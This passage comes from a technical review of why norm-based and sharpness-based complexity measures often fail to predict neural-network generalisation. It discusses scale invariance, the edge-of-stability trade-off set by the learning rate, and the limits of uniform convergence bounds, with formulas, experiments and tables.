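Zhang and Louis make the separation between norm and function exact with a theorem that extends a 2019 result by Li and Arora. It compares two training runs of a scale-invariant network. One uses a fixed learning rate $\eta_0$, fixed weight decay $\lambda$ and momentum. In the other, the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time to match. For a suitable constant $\alpha$ below 1, the learning rate and weights of the growing run (marked with a tilde) at step $t$ are

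$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1},\qquad \tilde\theta_t=\alpha^{-t}\theta_t .$$

At every step, the two sets of weights point in the same direction, so the runs compute the same function. The learning rate has to grow with the square of the weights' length because longer weights have smaller gradients and also need a longer step to turn through the same angle.

Without momentum, setting $\alpha=1-\lambda\eta_0$ removes the need for weight decay in the run with the growing learning rate. With $\lambda=0.0005$ and $\eta_0=0.1$, $\alpha$ is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the learning rate has grown about 22,000-fold and the weights are about 148 times as long as in the run with the fixed learning rate, but the two networks make the same prediction for every image.

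To test this, Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST with normalisation after each hidden layer and a frozen output layer. They varied how fast the learning rate grew, with and without weight decay. Test error stayed close to 10% throughout, while the PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude. The experiment confirms that these measures respond to changes in scale alone. It can't show how much of their response to an ordinary change in learning rate comes from scale, because going from 0.01 to 0.1 also changes the function the network learns.

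### Ordinary changes in training

To study ordinary changes, Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, without early stopping. They focused on the path norm because many researchers consider it the strongest of the norms, partly because rescaling between layers does not affect it. Test error was similar in all three training set-ups.

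| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few training images | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about $10^5$ | steady fall, faster than the test error |
| Adam, 0.01 | about $10^{-1}$ | changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | fall by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm seems to explain why more data helps when the network is trained with SGD, but not when it is trained with Adam at the same learning rate, even though the network learns about as well with both.

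Some of the difference may come from how long training went on. In a related experiment, the SGD network first classified every training image correctly after about 27 passes through the data, and its path norm then declined slowly. The Adam network got there after about 114 passes, and its path norm rose from about 0.01 towards 1 before that point and kept rising afterwards. Zhang and Louis suggest that the weights can keep growing without improving the classifier, because larger scores slightly lower the cross-entropy loss even when every answer is already right. They think that Adam amplifies this drift and SGD with momentum restrains it. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues limited the drift by stopping at a fixed loss, so the path norm was probably more stable in their experiments than in the ResNet-50 curves.

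The learning rate can even reverse how a measure responds to random labels. Zhang and Louis trained with SGD and momentum on 10,000 examples and randomised a growing share of the labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm lay between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as more labels were randomised. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Neyshabur and colleagues' encouraging finding that norms are higher relative to the margin after training on random labels may therefore depend on the learning rate.

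ResNet-50 trained with SGD on 10,000 MNIST images had a test error of 2.2% and a path norm of about 2,980. Zhang and Louis then rearranged the pixels at random, independently for training and test images, which left little usable signal. Test error rose to 46%, but the path norm fell to about 117. A lower path norm is supposed to indicate better generalisation, so the measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

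The PAC-Bayes measure with the squared weights in its numerator is less sensitive than the path norm to changes in the optimiser or learning rate, but it barely changes with the difficulty of the data. With the same architecture and hyperparameters, it gave nearly identical values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different. It also fell at nearly the same rate on all three as the training set grew, whereas the test error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis contrast it with a marginal-likelihood bound, which is based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels. That bound ordered the three data sets correctly.

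### A spread score at matched test error

Individual curves can mislead, so Zhang and Louis also defined a score for how much a measure varies among networks that do equally well. They take all pairs of runs, $r$ and $s$, whose test errors differ by no more than one percentage point, and compute the median of

$$|\log C_r-\log C_s| ,$$

where $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the values of the measure and the logarithm is natural. A score of 0 means that the measure hardly varies among such networks. A score of $x$ means that it typically differs by a factor of $e^x$, so 0.69 corresponds to a factor of two.

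The runs covered FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the Network-in-Network design on which the two large experiments based their models. For each combination of data set and architecture, the learning rate took seven values from 0.001 to 0.1. The optimiser was Adam or SGD with momentum, and training stopped either when the network first classified every training image correctly or when the loss fell below 0.01. Each setting had eight seeds. The table gives the median score over the six combinations, along with the granulated score for learning rate on CIFAR-10 from Jiang and colleagues' fuller list of results.

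| Measure | Spread score | Typical factor | Learning-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, disturbance scaled to each weight | 0.084 | 1.09 | 0.508 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 0.135 | 1.14 | 0.744 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 | −0.234 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.516 | 1.7 | 0.705 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.895 | 2.4 | 0.174 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 | 0.216 |
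| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 | −0.718 |

Two networks with nearly the same test error typically differ by a factor of more than two in Frobenius norm and about four in distance from initialisation. Random seeds don't explain these differences. When Zhang and Louis compared only runs with different hyperparameters and subtracted the spread between runs that differed only in seed, the scores for the two measures were even higher, at 1.10 and 1.61.

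The last two columns show that the measures that vary least at equal test error, apart from parameter count, tended to predict the effect of the learning rate better, and that the least stable measure in the table ranked most pairs backwards. This is what one would expect if changes unrelated to the function were hiding the part of each measure that predicts generalisation. The inverse margin is an exception, and so is a version of the scaled PAC-Bayes measure with the distance from initialisation in its numerator, which has a spread of 0.103 and a learning-rate score of −0.035.

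The spread score has its own weakness, which matters most for the products of norms. Multiplying a measure by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but raising the measure to a power does not. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms has a spread of 46, a factor of about $10^{20}$, and the product of spectral norms has a spread of 65, a factor of about $10^{28}$. Taking the $L$-th root of each product, where $L$ is the number of layers, lowers the scores to 0.65 and 0.86, yet the root ranks networks of equal depth in exactly the same order as the product. The large scores come from multiplying modest differences over dozens of layers, and are not evidence that a product ranks networks any worse than its root.

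### Does this explain the two large experiments?

The spread score compares pairs of networks with nearly the same test error, and Dziugaite and colleagues gave such pairs little or no weight. Instability at matched test error therefore can't directly cause their sign-errors. It has to affect pairs whose gaps do differ as well. If the norm varied randomly, the measure would rank those pairs no better than chance and score near 0. To reach −0.718, the distance from initialisation has to move consistently in the wrong direction. The perpendicular gradient can produce this consistent movement because it makes the weights longer at higher learning rates.

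The difficulty is that both large experiments took steps against exactly this effect. Their networks used batch normalisation, and before computing any measure they merged each normalisation layer into the weights before it. Jiang and colleagues did so because Dinh and colleagues had shown in 2017 that rewriting a network's weights can easily manipulate measures such as sharpness. After training, a normalised unit computes

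$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{s}+\beta ,$$

where $w$ holds the incoming weights, $x$ the inputs, $\mu$ and $s$ the stored mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ two further trained numbers. Merging replaces $w$ by $\gamma w/s$. If training has made $w$ ten times as long without changing its direction, $s$ is ten times as large too, and the merged weights are the same as before. The growth that the perpendicular gradient predicts for $w$ therefore disappears. In the test with the growing learning rate, merging would have cancelled the growth in the same way, so the measures there must have used the raw weights.

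Merging doesn't remove the freedom to rescale one layer against the next. If all the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in a layer double, its outputs double, and the next layer's normalisation divides the factor out. The loss therefore doesn't depend on their common scale, so gradient steps increase their norm just as they increase that of $w$. In the merged network, this growth makes the layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller, as in the ReLU example. It is hard to say whether the total norm would rise or fall. If $\gamma$ grew by the same factor in every layer, the changes would cancel everywhere except at the two ends of the network.

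Some of the measures scored by Jiang and colleagues are unaffected by this remaining freedom to rescale weights, so their scores can show whether it explains the failures. The product of spectral norms is unchanged when one layer grows and the next shrinks by the same factor, yet it ranked most networks backwards when the learning rate changed. The product of Frobenius norms and the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms have the same invariance and did well. Rescaling single units by different amounts could still alter these three measures, but it can't alter the path norm, which did only a little better than chance. Invariance to rescaling therefore doesn't separate the measures that succeeded from those that failed, and something else must explain why the product of spectral norms ranked networks backwards.

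These scores support a weaker claim, that making a measure less dependent on scale sometimes helps. Scaling the disturbance to the size of each weight raises the sharpness measure's score from 0.711 to 0.762 for learning rate but barely changes it for width, from 0.263 to 0.269. The same scaling raises the score for the inverse of the disturbance tolerated in the PAC-Bayes measure from 0.056 to 0.195 for width but lowers it from 0.744 to 0.505 for learning rate.

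Rescaling is also only a small part of how a network's weights can change without changing its outputs. *Flat oceans* (2026) examines small ReLU networks with 64 units per layer, trained on MNIST, and counts the independent directions in which the weights can move without, to a first approximation, changing the outputs on 10,000 images. One network had 3,221 such directions. Rescaling accounted for 192 of them, and all but 18 of the rest lay in a space constructed layer by layer. A measure can therefore be invariant to rescaling and still change along thousands of the other directions. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable, but doesn't require it of the measures it studies. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a sharpness measure invariant to rescaling, calls this invariance necessary but not sufficient.

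The evidence from Zhang and Louis concerns the learning rate, the optimiser and the stopping rule. They did not vary width within an architecture, but the same reasoning extends to it. If we replace each hidden unit in the earlier small network, whose path norm is 5, with two copies and divide all the weights by $\sqrt2$, the network becomes twice as wide but computes the same function. Its Frobenius norm and its product of spectral norms are unchanged, its parameter count doubles, and its path norm falls to $5/\sqrt2\approx3.5$. So the path norm can fall with width for a reason unrelated to generalisation. Wider networks tended to have slightly smaller generalisation gaps, so this effect may partly explain why the path norm was among the better measures for width in Jiang and colleagues.

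Stability alone is also weak evidence that a measure is useful. The parameter count has a perfect spread score because the learning rate and optimiser cannot affect it, so it cannot predict their effect on generalisation. It scored −0.909 for depth. Zhang and Louis regard stability as necessary for a useful measure but not as an explanation of generalisation.

### Should a measure respond to the optimiser?

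One could argue that this sensitivity is useful, because the optimiser, learning rate and batch size shape the implicit bias of training, and some of the solutions this bias favours generalise better than others. A measure that ignored the choice of optimiser would not capture these differences.

Zhang and Louis agree that the optimiser can change the learned function, and that a measure should then change with the test error. They object to measures that change a lot when only the scale of the weights has changed, or when a small adjustment to training has left the test error and the predictions essentially the same. To separate these cases from real changes in the function, they recommend comparing networks at a shared milestone, such as the first time each classifies all its training images correctly, or using the growing learning rate, which provably leaves the function unchanged.

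The growing learning rate guarantees identical functions, but the experiments at issue don't train networks that way. A shared milestone guarantees very little, because two networks that fit every training image can still classify new ones differently, and even networks with equal test errors may misclassify different images. Some of the spread in the norms could therefore reflect real differences between functions. This hardly matters for predicting the gap, because a fourfold difference in norm between two networks with the same gap is unhelpful whatever its cause, but it matters a great deal for the hypothesis about the wrong object, which requires the norm to change while the function stays the same.

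Zhang and Louis propose an experiment that would come closer to settling this. They would save a network just after it first fits all the training data, resume training with a different optimiser, and check whether the measure starts to drift in the other direction while the test error stays the same.

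## Second explanation: the learning rate trades small norm against low sharpness

Rescaling does not explain why the distance from initialisation and the product of spectral norms mostly ranked networks backwards when the learning rate changed. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*. They argue that gradient descent has at least two implicit biases. Very small steps favour solutions with small weights, and large steps rule out sharp solutions. These biases usually favour different solutions, and the learning rate sets the balance between them. Above a certain learning rate, increasing it further tends to produce a network with larger weights and lower sharpness.

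### Why large steps rule out sharp solutions

In this work, sharpness means the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, where curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance $r$ in the most curved direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 S r^2$, where $S$ is the sharpness.

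Consider only that direction, and let $x$ be the distance of the weights from the bottom of the valley. The slope there is $Sx$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x-\eta S x=(1-\eta S)\,x .$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta S$. Suppose the sharpness is 200. At a learning rate of 0.009 the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it, and after 20 steps the distance is about 1% of what it was. At a learning rate of 0.011 the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots and lands further away, and after 20 steps the distance is 38 times as large. The distance grows when the factor is below −1, so gradient descent is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

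The loss of a real network is not a perfect parabola, so this calculation holds only locally. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set rather than a random sample. The sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below $2/\eta$. Once it crossed $2/\eta$, the weights swung back and forth along the most curved direction, further each time, until the loss jumped. The loss still fell over longer periods, though not at every step, and the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$. They call this regime the edge of stability.

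The learning rate thus caps sharpness. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 0.01 to about 0.0067 after 6,000 steps, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new threshold. They could not explain why sharpness keeps rising or how training avoids diverging. The cap also applies to the final network. Matveev and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild conditions and from almost any starting point, gradient descent cannot converge to a solution whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

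### The critical learning rate

The cap matters only if the network would otherwise become sharper than the cap allows. With extremely small steps, the weights follow a smooth downhill path from their starting values, which researchers call gradient flow. Let $s_{\text{GF}}$ be the highest sharpness on that path up to the point where training stops. The critical learning rate is

$$\eta_c=\frac{2}{s_{\text{GF}}} .$$

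If the highest sharpness on the path is 200, the critical rate is 2/200 = 0.01. A learning rate of 0.005 allows a sharpness of up to 400, which the path never reaches, so the cap has no effect. A rate of 0.02 caps the sharpness at 100. The weights leave the path soon after their sharpness reaches 100, and training can settle only at a solution flatter than the one at the end of the path.

The critical rate depends on the data, the network, the starting weights and the stopping point. Training to a lower loss usually lowers it, because the path leads into sharper regions. Cohen and colleagues followed the path for a 19-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the critical rate was about 0.0009. Training at or below that rate would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a rate of 0.16. For such networks, any rate a practitioner would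 choose for full-batch training is above the critical one.

The bias towards small weights comes from the path that gradient flow follows. Theorists have proved for several simplified models that gradient flow from weights close to zero ends near the smallest-norm solution that fits the data. These proofs do not extend to ordinary deep networks, so Matveev and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the norm rises once the cap on sharpness forces the weights off that path.

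### What happened to norm, sharpness and test loss

Their basic network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. They trained it on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent without momentum. For each setting, they computed the gradient-flow path numerically, then trained from the same starting weights at 20 or more learning rates, from a quarter of the critical rate up to rates at which training diverged. They stopped every run at the same training loss.

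Below the critical rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed with the learning rate and stayed close to those of gradient flow. Above it, with a squared-error loss, the sharpness fell along the curve $2/\eta$ while the norm rose. The sum of the absolute weights, the Frobenius norm of the whole network and the nuclear norm (the sum of each matrix's singular values) all showed this trend. The distance from initialisation was also roughly constant below the critical rate and rose steadily above it.

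With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness climbs to about $2/\eta$ during training and then drops, so it ends below that value. Cohen and colleagues attribute the drop to margins growing late in training, since cross-entropy has little curvature when margins are large. The final sharpness still fell as the learning rate rose.

Matveev and colleagues repeated the experiment with deeper networks, convolutional networks, a 20-layer residual network, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), the full data sets and several stopping levels. The trade-off appeared in nearly all of these. There were two notable exceptions:

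- On MNIST, networks with two hidden layers of 400, 600 or 2,000 units had a norm that first fell above the critical rate and then stayed nearly constant. Matveev and colleagues suspect that their range of learning rates was too narrow to show the later rise.
- When the starting weights were ten times larger than usual, the final norm was very high and fell as the learning rate rose. The theory of the small-norm bias assumes a start near zero, so it gives no reason to expect the usual pattern here.

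The learning rate that gave the smallest norm never gave the lowest test loss. In some settings the test loss was lowest at the highest learning rates, and in others it was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate rate. The table shows this for fully connected ReLU networks trained on 5,000 images.

| Data | Loss function | Hidden layers | Learning rate with the lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
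| MNIST | squared error | 2 of 200 units | intermediate, at all four stopping levels |
| MNIST | cross-entropy | 2 of 200 units | intermediate |
| CIFAR-10 | squared error | 2 of 200 units | high end, though less clearly at one of four stopping levels |
| CIFAR-10 | squared error | 2 of 400, 600 or 2,000 units | high end |
| CIFAR-10 | squared error | 4 or 6, of 200 to 600 units | intermediate |
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 2 of 200 units | intermediate |

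Since all runs in a setting stopped at the same training loss, any difference in their test loss equals the difference in their generalisation gaps, measured in loss. This gap need not match the gap in error rates, because under cross-entropy a network with larger scores has a higher loss on each confident mistake. Its test loss can therefore rise while it misclassifies the same number of images.

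### A model with two weights

Matveev and colleagues also analysed a model small enough to solve by hand, a diagonal linear network. With two inputs, it has two weights and predicts $w_1^2x_1+w_2^2x_2$. They trained it on a single example with input (0.5, 3) and target 1, so any weights with $0.5\,w_1^2+3\,w_2^2=1$ fit the training data perfectly. At these solutions, the sharpness of the loss is

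$$S=4\left(x_1^2w_1^2+x_2^2w_2^2\right).$$

The solution with the smallest norm uses only the large input, because a small weight on 3 is enough to produce 1. But the formula for $S$ multiplies each weight by the square of its input, so relying on the large input makes the loss sharp. The flattest solution uses only the small input, which requires a large weight.

To measure generalisation, they assumed that new data have inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and targets equal to $x_1+x_2$ plus noise. The ideal squared weights are then both 1, but these do not fit the one training example. Their formulas give the following values for three of the solutions that do.

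| Solution | $w_1^2,\ w_2^2$ | Squared norm | Sharpness | Expected loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0, 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 1.22 |
| Best on new data | 0.86, 0.19 | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.84 |
| Flattest | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |

Gradient flow from a start near zero ends close to the smallest-norm solution, so the critical rate is about 2/12, or 0.17. At a rate of about 0.26, the cap on sharpness equals the sharpness of the best solution. A higher rate pushes the weights past that solution towards the flattest one, but training diverges before they reach it. The expected loss is therefore U-shaped in the learning rate, and its minimum is at neither the smallest norm nor the lowest sharpness.

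A model with two weights trained on one example is much simpler than a deep network. An appendix extends the comparison to many random examples, where small learning rates favour solutions with a small sum of squared weights and large ones favour solutions whose largest weight is small. Which kind of solution generalises better depends on the problem. In a toy classification task in the same paper, the flattest classifier made fewer errors than the one with the largest margin, which small learning rates favour.

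### What follows for norm-based measures

If two learning rates are both below the critical rate, the trained networks have almost equal norms, so a norm-based measure can't predict which generalises better. Above the critical rate, a higher learning rate tends to raise the norm and lower the sharpness, whether or not generalisation improves. Between the critical rate and the best rate, the generalisation gap shrinks as the learning rate rises, so sharpness predicts the direction of the change correctly and the norm does not. Beyond the best rate, the gap grows again and the reverse is true.

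Suppose the critical rate is 0.01 and the gap is smallest at 0.05. Going from 0.02 to 0.05 lowers the cap on sharpness from 100 to 40, raises the norm and shrinks the gap. Going from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the cap from 40 to 20 and raises the norm again, but the gap grows. An experimenter who tested only 0.02 and 0.05 would conclude that sharpness predicts the gap and the norm doesn't, while one who tested only 0.05 and 0.1 would conclude the opposite.

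This fits the learning-rate scores of Jiang and colleagues for the distance from initialisation and the sharpness bound, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. It fits the Frobenius norm less well. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, that norm ranked slightly more pairs correctly than incorrectly, but Matveev and colleagues found that it usually rose with the learning rate. Weight decay may be part of the reason, since Jiang and colleagues varied it and Matveev and colleagues used plain gradient descent. Matveev and colleagues did not measure the product of spectral norms or the path norm, so their results apply to those measures only by analogy.

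The trade-off overlaps with the first explanation in networks with normalisation layers. If the whole network is scale invariant, making the weights $c$ times longer divides the sharpness by $c^2$, so the trade-off could come entirely from scale. But Matveev and colleagues also found it in networks without normalisation, so scale cannot fully explain it.

### Small batches, momentum and larger networks

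Practitioners almost never train on the full batch, and neither large experiment did. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) studied small-batch training in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, mainly on subsets of CIFAR-10. The sharpness settled below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches made it settle lower. Another quantity, "batch sharpness", rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed near it at different learning rates and batch sizes. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients.

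A higher learning rate therefore still leads to flatter solutions under stochastic gradient descent, but the batch size also matters, and $2/s_{\text{GF}}$ no longer marks exactly where the cap begins to act. Cohen and colleagues show that in full-batch training, the common form of momentum raises the threshold to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the previous step carried over. With $\beta=0.9$, this is $3.8/\eta$. With small batches, momentum has the opposite effect and holds the batch sharpness below $2/\eta$, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026).

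When Matveev and colleagues trained their basic network with stochastic gradient descent, the norm still rose as the sharpness fell. Two newer optimisers, Shampoo and Muon, also showed the trade-off on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the sharpness rose again at large learning rates.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker than it looks from the list of architectures. Estimating sharpness takes a lot of computation, so most of the networks were small. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of 1 for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the residual network, whereas both large experiments trained to 0.01. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of 2.3, so at a loss of 1 the transformer was still far from fitting its training data.

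Width may also affect the critical learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less during training in wider networks, so the same learning rate could be above the critical rate for a narrow network and below it for a wide one. A norm might then depend on the learning rate in the narrow network but hardly at all in the wide one.

### Does sharpness track generalisation?

The argument of Matveev and colleagues requires only that a higher learning rate lowers the sharpness and raises the norm, not that flat solutions generalise well. Replacing norms with sharpness as a complexity measure does require flat solutions to generalise well, and researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports that.

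The case for sharpness as a predictor of generalisation rests partly on the large-batch results that Keskar and colleagues reported in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) refers to abundant empirical and theoretical evidence that flatter minima are associated with better generalisation. The usual intuition is that the test loss looks like the training loss shifted slightly sideways, and a small shift raises the loss only a little at the bottom of a wide valley. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) objects that nothing justifies this picture. If the test loss differs from the training loss by a random perturbation instead of a shift, the gap between them can be larger at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

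Another problem is that rescaling the weights distorts sharpness, as Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). It can also flatten solutions that generalise badly, according to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026). One could reply that ordinary training never produces such contrived weights.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) answered that reply in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* with networks that ordinary training does produce. They trained an 11-layer image network without normalisation on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, with batches of 100 or 5,000 images. A higher learning rate gave a flatter solution with either batch size. With small batches it also improved test accuracy, but with large batches test accuracy levelled off while sharpness kept falling. Some small-batch networks had much higher test accuracy than large-batch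 networks of similar sharpness.

They also raised the learning rate and batch size together at a fixed ratio. Sharpness fell, but test accuracy stayed about the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation also made the large-batch networks flatter without making them more accurate. Low sharpness alone therefore does not give the benefit of a high learning rate. These results are also relevant to the work of Matveev and colleagues, because a higher learning rate helps least in full-batch training.

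Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness, which scales the disturbance to each weight by that weight's size and so avoids the rescaling problem. Across 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet image dataset, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among fifty language models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on test sets where their error rates varied widely.

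Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is the most similar to the two large ones. They trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers, varying the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation and the data augmentation, and kept only networks with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same augmentation, those with lower sharpness tended to have lower test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

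In both kinds of network, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, whether or not the higher rate improved generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness mainly tracks training settings such as the learning rate, whose effect on generalisation can be good or bad. This explains how sharpness could do so well in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues. They left out augmentation and compared networks that differed in one hyperparameter at a time, which is in effect the within-group comparison in which sharpness succeeds.

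Theoretical results are also mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three kinds of case. In the first, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In the third, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, but the algorithms still reach ones that do, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

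*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) describes a two-layer ReLU network in which norm predicts generalisation better than flatness does. The network can fit the training data either by memorising it or by using structure that the examples share. Both solutions have the same average curvature, so flatness does not distinguish them, but with enough training examples the one that generalises has the smaller norm. The paper also reports experiments on grokking, where a network does well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. In these experiments, flatness was not necessary for generalisation, but training that favoured flat solutions made it happen much sooner.

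## Third explanation: bounds over a whole class of networks miss what training does

A third explanation concerns the theorems from which many complexity measures come. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that nearly all of these theorems rely on uniform convergence. They also built cases in which no form of uniform convergence gives a useful guarantee, even though the classifier makes almost no mistakes on new data.

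### One guarantee for every network

If we fix a network before seeing any data, and it misclassifies 10% of all images, its error on 10,000 random images will almost certainly lie between 9% and 11%. This reasoning fails if the network was trained on those 10,000 images, because training fits the weights to them. A network that has memorised them has a training error of zero, whatever its error on new images.

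Uniform convergence avoids the problem by covering every network that training might have chosen. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of networks, $L(h)$ the error of network $h$ on unseen data and $\hat L_S(h)$ its error on the training set $S$. The uniform convergence bound is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\big|L(h)-\hat L_S(h)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon ,$$

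where "sup" means the largest value over the class. If the inequality holds for all the networks at once, it holds for the trained one, however training picked it.

However, $\epsilon$ depends on the worst network in the class. The class of all networks with a given architecture includes networks that memorise random labels, so its bound is useless. Theorists therefore shrink the class, for example to networks whose norms are no larger than the trained network's. The norm then appears in the bound, and many norm-based measures are such bounds without their constants. Such a measure describes the size of a class that contains the trained network, and other networks in that class may generalise much worse.

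Nagarajan and Kolter say a satisfactory bound should be small, vary with width and depth as the generalisation gap does, apply to the network that training produces, and grow as more labels are randomised. They add that it should fall as fast as the gap when the training set grows. Norms, unlike the parameter count, can grow with the training set, so replacing the count with norms brought that growth into the bounds.

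### Norms that grow with the training set

To measure the growth, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The last column below gives the effect of training on eight times as many images, calculated from their growth rates.

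| Quantity | Growth with training set size $m$ | Effect of eight times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $m^{-0.43}$ | falls to 41% of its value |
| Distance from initialisation | at least $m^{0.4}$ | at least 2.3 times as large |
| Product of spectral norms | $m$ | 8 times as large |
| Two norm-based bounds | at least $m^{0.68}$ | at least 4.1 times as large |

One of the two bounds is that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. The other, which Neyshabur and colleagues published in 2018, is, without logarithmic factors and constants,

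$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt m}\ \prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_i-W_i^0\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}\ ,$$

where $B$ is the largest length of an input and $h$ is the width. The $\sqrt m$ in the denominator should make the bound shrink as the data grow. But the product of spectral norms grows in proportion to $m$ itself, which more than cancels it.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several changes that might have removed the growth. The bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$ when they replaced the margin of 10 with the median margin, which half of the training images fall below. Measuring distance from another fixed point would not help, because two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended up further apart as $m$ grew. With a squared-error loss, the distance from initialisation grew as $m^{0.35}$. The bounds also grew at widths of 128 and 2,000.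 The bounds did better in shallower networks, but even with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units their norm part was almost flat, falling as $m^{-0.066}$ while the test error fell as $m^{-0.35}$.

The batch size made the most difference. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell as $m^{-0.44}$. Few people train with a batch size of 1, so this result better reflects ordinary practice, where the bounds move in the right direction but too slowly. Nagarajan and Kolter also fixed the training set at 16,384 images and varied only the batch size. Smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

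They suggest that small batches make the updates noisier and so carry the weights further from their starting values. Nagarajan (2021) points out a paradox in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Noise from small batches and large learning rates helps networks generalise, but it makes their generalisation harder to explain with these theorems.

### A good classifier with an empty guarantee

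One possible response is to choose a smaller class, and Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest one that could work. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a share $\delta$ of training sets, so they keep only the classifiers that the training method produces on the remaining sets. Any smaller class would leave out some of these classifiers, and the guarantee would not cover them.

The thesis gives the simplest example of how even this can fail. Suppose the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and a learner returns the true rule, except that it misclassifies the point $-x$ for every training input $x$. A new input has zero chance of being one of these points, so the error on new data is zero. But the points $-x$, correctly labelled, form a data set that was exactly as likely to occur as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. A guarantee that covers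 nearly all data sets at once must include some such cases.

That learner is artificial, but gradient steps on a linear classifier produce the same flaw. In the example of Nagarajan and Kolter, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and each input has two parts. The signal part is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise part $x_2$ consists of $D$ independent normal numbers, each with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step with learning rate 1 for each example. This gives

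$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label.

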